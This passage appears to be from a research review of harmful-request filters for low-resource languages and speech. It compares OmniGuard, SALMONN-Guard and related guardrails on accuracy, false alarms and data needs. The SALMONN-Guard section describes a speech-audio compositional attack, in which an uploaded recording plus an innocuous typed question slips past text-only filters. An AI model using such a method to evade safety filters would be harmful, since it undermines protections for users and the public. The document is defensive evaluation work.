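The score is the average cosine similarity of matching sentences minus that of sentences with different meanings. If these averages are 0.90 and 0.85 at one layer, and 0.70 and 0.20 at another, the scores are 0.05 and 0.50. The second layer is the better choice even though its matching sentences are less similar, because its activations depend more on meaning.

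In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 had the highest score across 53 languages. Verma and colleagues averaged each request's activations at that layer and fed the average to a neural network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 2,800 labelled English examples and machine translations of them into 28 other languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Maori. They also used artificially encoded English, which the figures below exclude.

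| Filter | High-resource text | Low-resource text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 |
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 |

These figures are accuracy percentages. OmniGuard had the highest accuracy in low-resource languages and the smallest gap, 2.7 points. PolyGuard was more accurate in high-resource languages.

However, as with CREST, most of the test sets contain only harmful text, so they cannot measure false alarms. Another filter in the study flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy was close to zero on nine of the 13 sets and between 39 and 50 percent on the other four, so only those four contain much harmless text. PolyGuard was about one to three points more accurate than OmniGuard on all four. OmniGuard's lead in low-resource languages may therefore come partly from flagging more text of every kind.

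OmniGuard's accuracy also depends on how well the underlying model processes the language. It tended to detect harm more accurately in languages where Llama was better at telling positive opinions from negative ones. If Llama cannot separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, its activations give a classifier little information for detecting harm.

#### Low-resource languages and speech were tested separately

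For audio, Verma and colleagues built another classifier on a different model, LLaMA-Omni 8B. They chose which of the model's layers to use by comparing recordings with their transcripts, then trained the classifier on English examples converted into speech. Its accuracy averaged 93.1 percent across nine audio test sets.

Of the sets converted from text to speech, only one includes harmless comments, and the classifier did worse on it. It labelled 82 percent of those recordings correctly, while OmniGuard labelled 93.2 percent correctly when given the same comments as English text. The two classifiers use different models, so speech may not be the cause of the gap.

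The OmniGuard paper reports no audio results in languages other than English. Its results for low-resource text and for speech come from separate classifiers and models, so they do not show that OmniGuard can detect a harmful request in spoken Swahili. To test that, researchers could choose a layer where the representations of Swahili recordings match those of English sentences with the same meaning, then measure detection there. Alignment between languages may not be enough for detection, since MuTox did poorly on Swahili recordings even though its encoder aligns speech and text across languages.

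### SALMONN-Guard: judging speech, sound and text together

Some requests are harmful only in the combination of a recording and a typed message. For example, a user might upload a conversation about a burglary and type, "How would I do what they describe?" A text filter that checks only the typed question would find nothing harmful in it.

*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail trained to defend against these attacks. SALMONN-Guard takes the recording and the typed text together as one input, needs no transcript, and can also use sounds other than speech. It either labels the input or refuses the request before the request reaches the protected model.

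The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 8,545 harmful and 1,828 harmless examples. They adjusted the language model, the audio encoder and the part that connects them. After three rounds of training on all the examples, they trained it for five more rounds on conversations, which were the hardest for it to learn.

The paper gives different figures for the share of harmful test items on which SALMONN-Guard failed. The abstract reports about 20 percent and the results table 11.3 percent. The table also gives separate rates for overlapping speech, conversations, and harmless speech mixed with harmful sounds. Weighting them by the number of test items gives:

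$$\frac{400 \times 12.93 + 717 \times 14.08 + 1364 \times 5.16}{2481} \approx 9.0\%$$

The same calculation gives 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so SALMONN-Guard did far better whichever of its figures is correct. But 1,764 of the 2,481 items are questions about whether a recording is harmful, or whether it is suitable to play to a child, for example. Only the other 717 items, which are conversations, test whether a model would help with something harmful.

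Yang and colleagues also count misunderstandings as failures, while most studies count them as harmless answers. Of SALMONN-Guard's 14.1 percent failure rate on conversations, 11.9 points were misunderstandings and only 2.2 were harmful answers. Counting misunderstandings as failures would be useful in a low-resource language, where a model could otherwise appear safe only because it understands the language poorly.

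SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. This test was probably too easy to measure over-refusal well, because no model had a false alarm rate above 4.75 percent. The recordings were also a control for the questions about harmful audio, so they do not show how often the guardrail would block a harmless conversation.

The harmful test prompts came from English datasets, and a speech synthesiser produced the spoken versions. The paper reports no results by language.

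### What a new language would require

The table shows what each method would need to handle spoken requests in a new language. The amounts of data come from the published experiments, and a new language might need more.

| Method | Speech recogniser | Labelled text | Labelled speech | Access to the model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | Yes | English may transfer, with a loss of accuracy | None in the new language for the text filter | No |
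| OmniGuard | No | 2,800 examples, translated if necessary | Spoken versions of those examples | Yes |
| SARSteer | No | One refusal sentence | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Yes |
| SALMONN-Guard | No | Harmful and harmless scripts | About 10,000 recordings | No |

English speech might reduce the need for recordings in the new language, but none of the papers tests this. Synthetic speech could also replace some recordings if a good synthesiser exists. The few-shot studies of abuse detection do not show that a few dozen labelled clips would be enough.

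OmniGuard and SARSteer need access to a model's activations, so the company that runs a closed model could use them, but an outside developer could not. The developer could still put AudioGuard or SALMONN-Guard in front of the model.

Safety methods that don't use a speech recogniser still need a system that can process the language. OmniGuard and SARSteer rely on the audio model's ability to process spoken Pashto, and SALMONN-Guard relies on Qwen2.5-Omni's.

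AudioGuard is easier to adapt because its parts are separate. For Malagasy, a developer could replace Whisper with the specially trained Omnilingual model, which made far fewer errors. The developer would still need to test the text filter in Malagasy. SALMONN-Guard's approach is more suitable for a language without an established writing system, but it requires far more labelled speech.

Common Voice now has enough validated Pashto recordings that building a better speech recogniser is a realistic first step. A developer could then test the filter on correct and automatic transcripts of a few hundred harmful and harmless requests recorded by Pashto speakers. Comparing the results would show whether to improve the recogniser or collect more labelled Pashto text.
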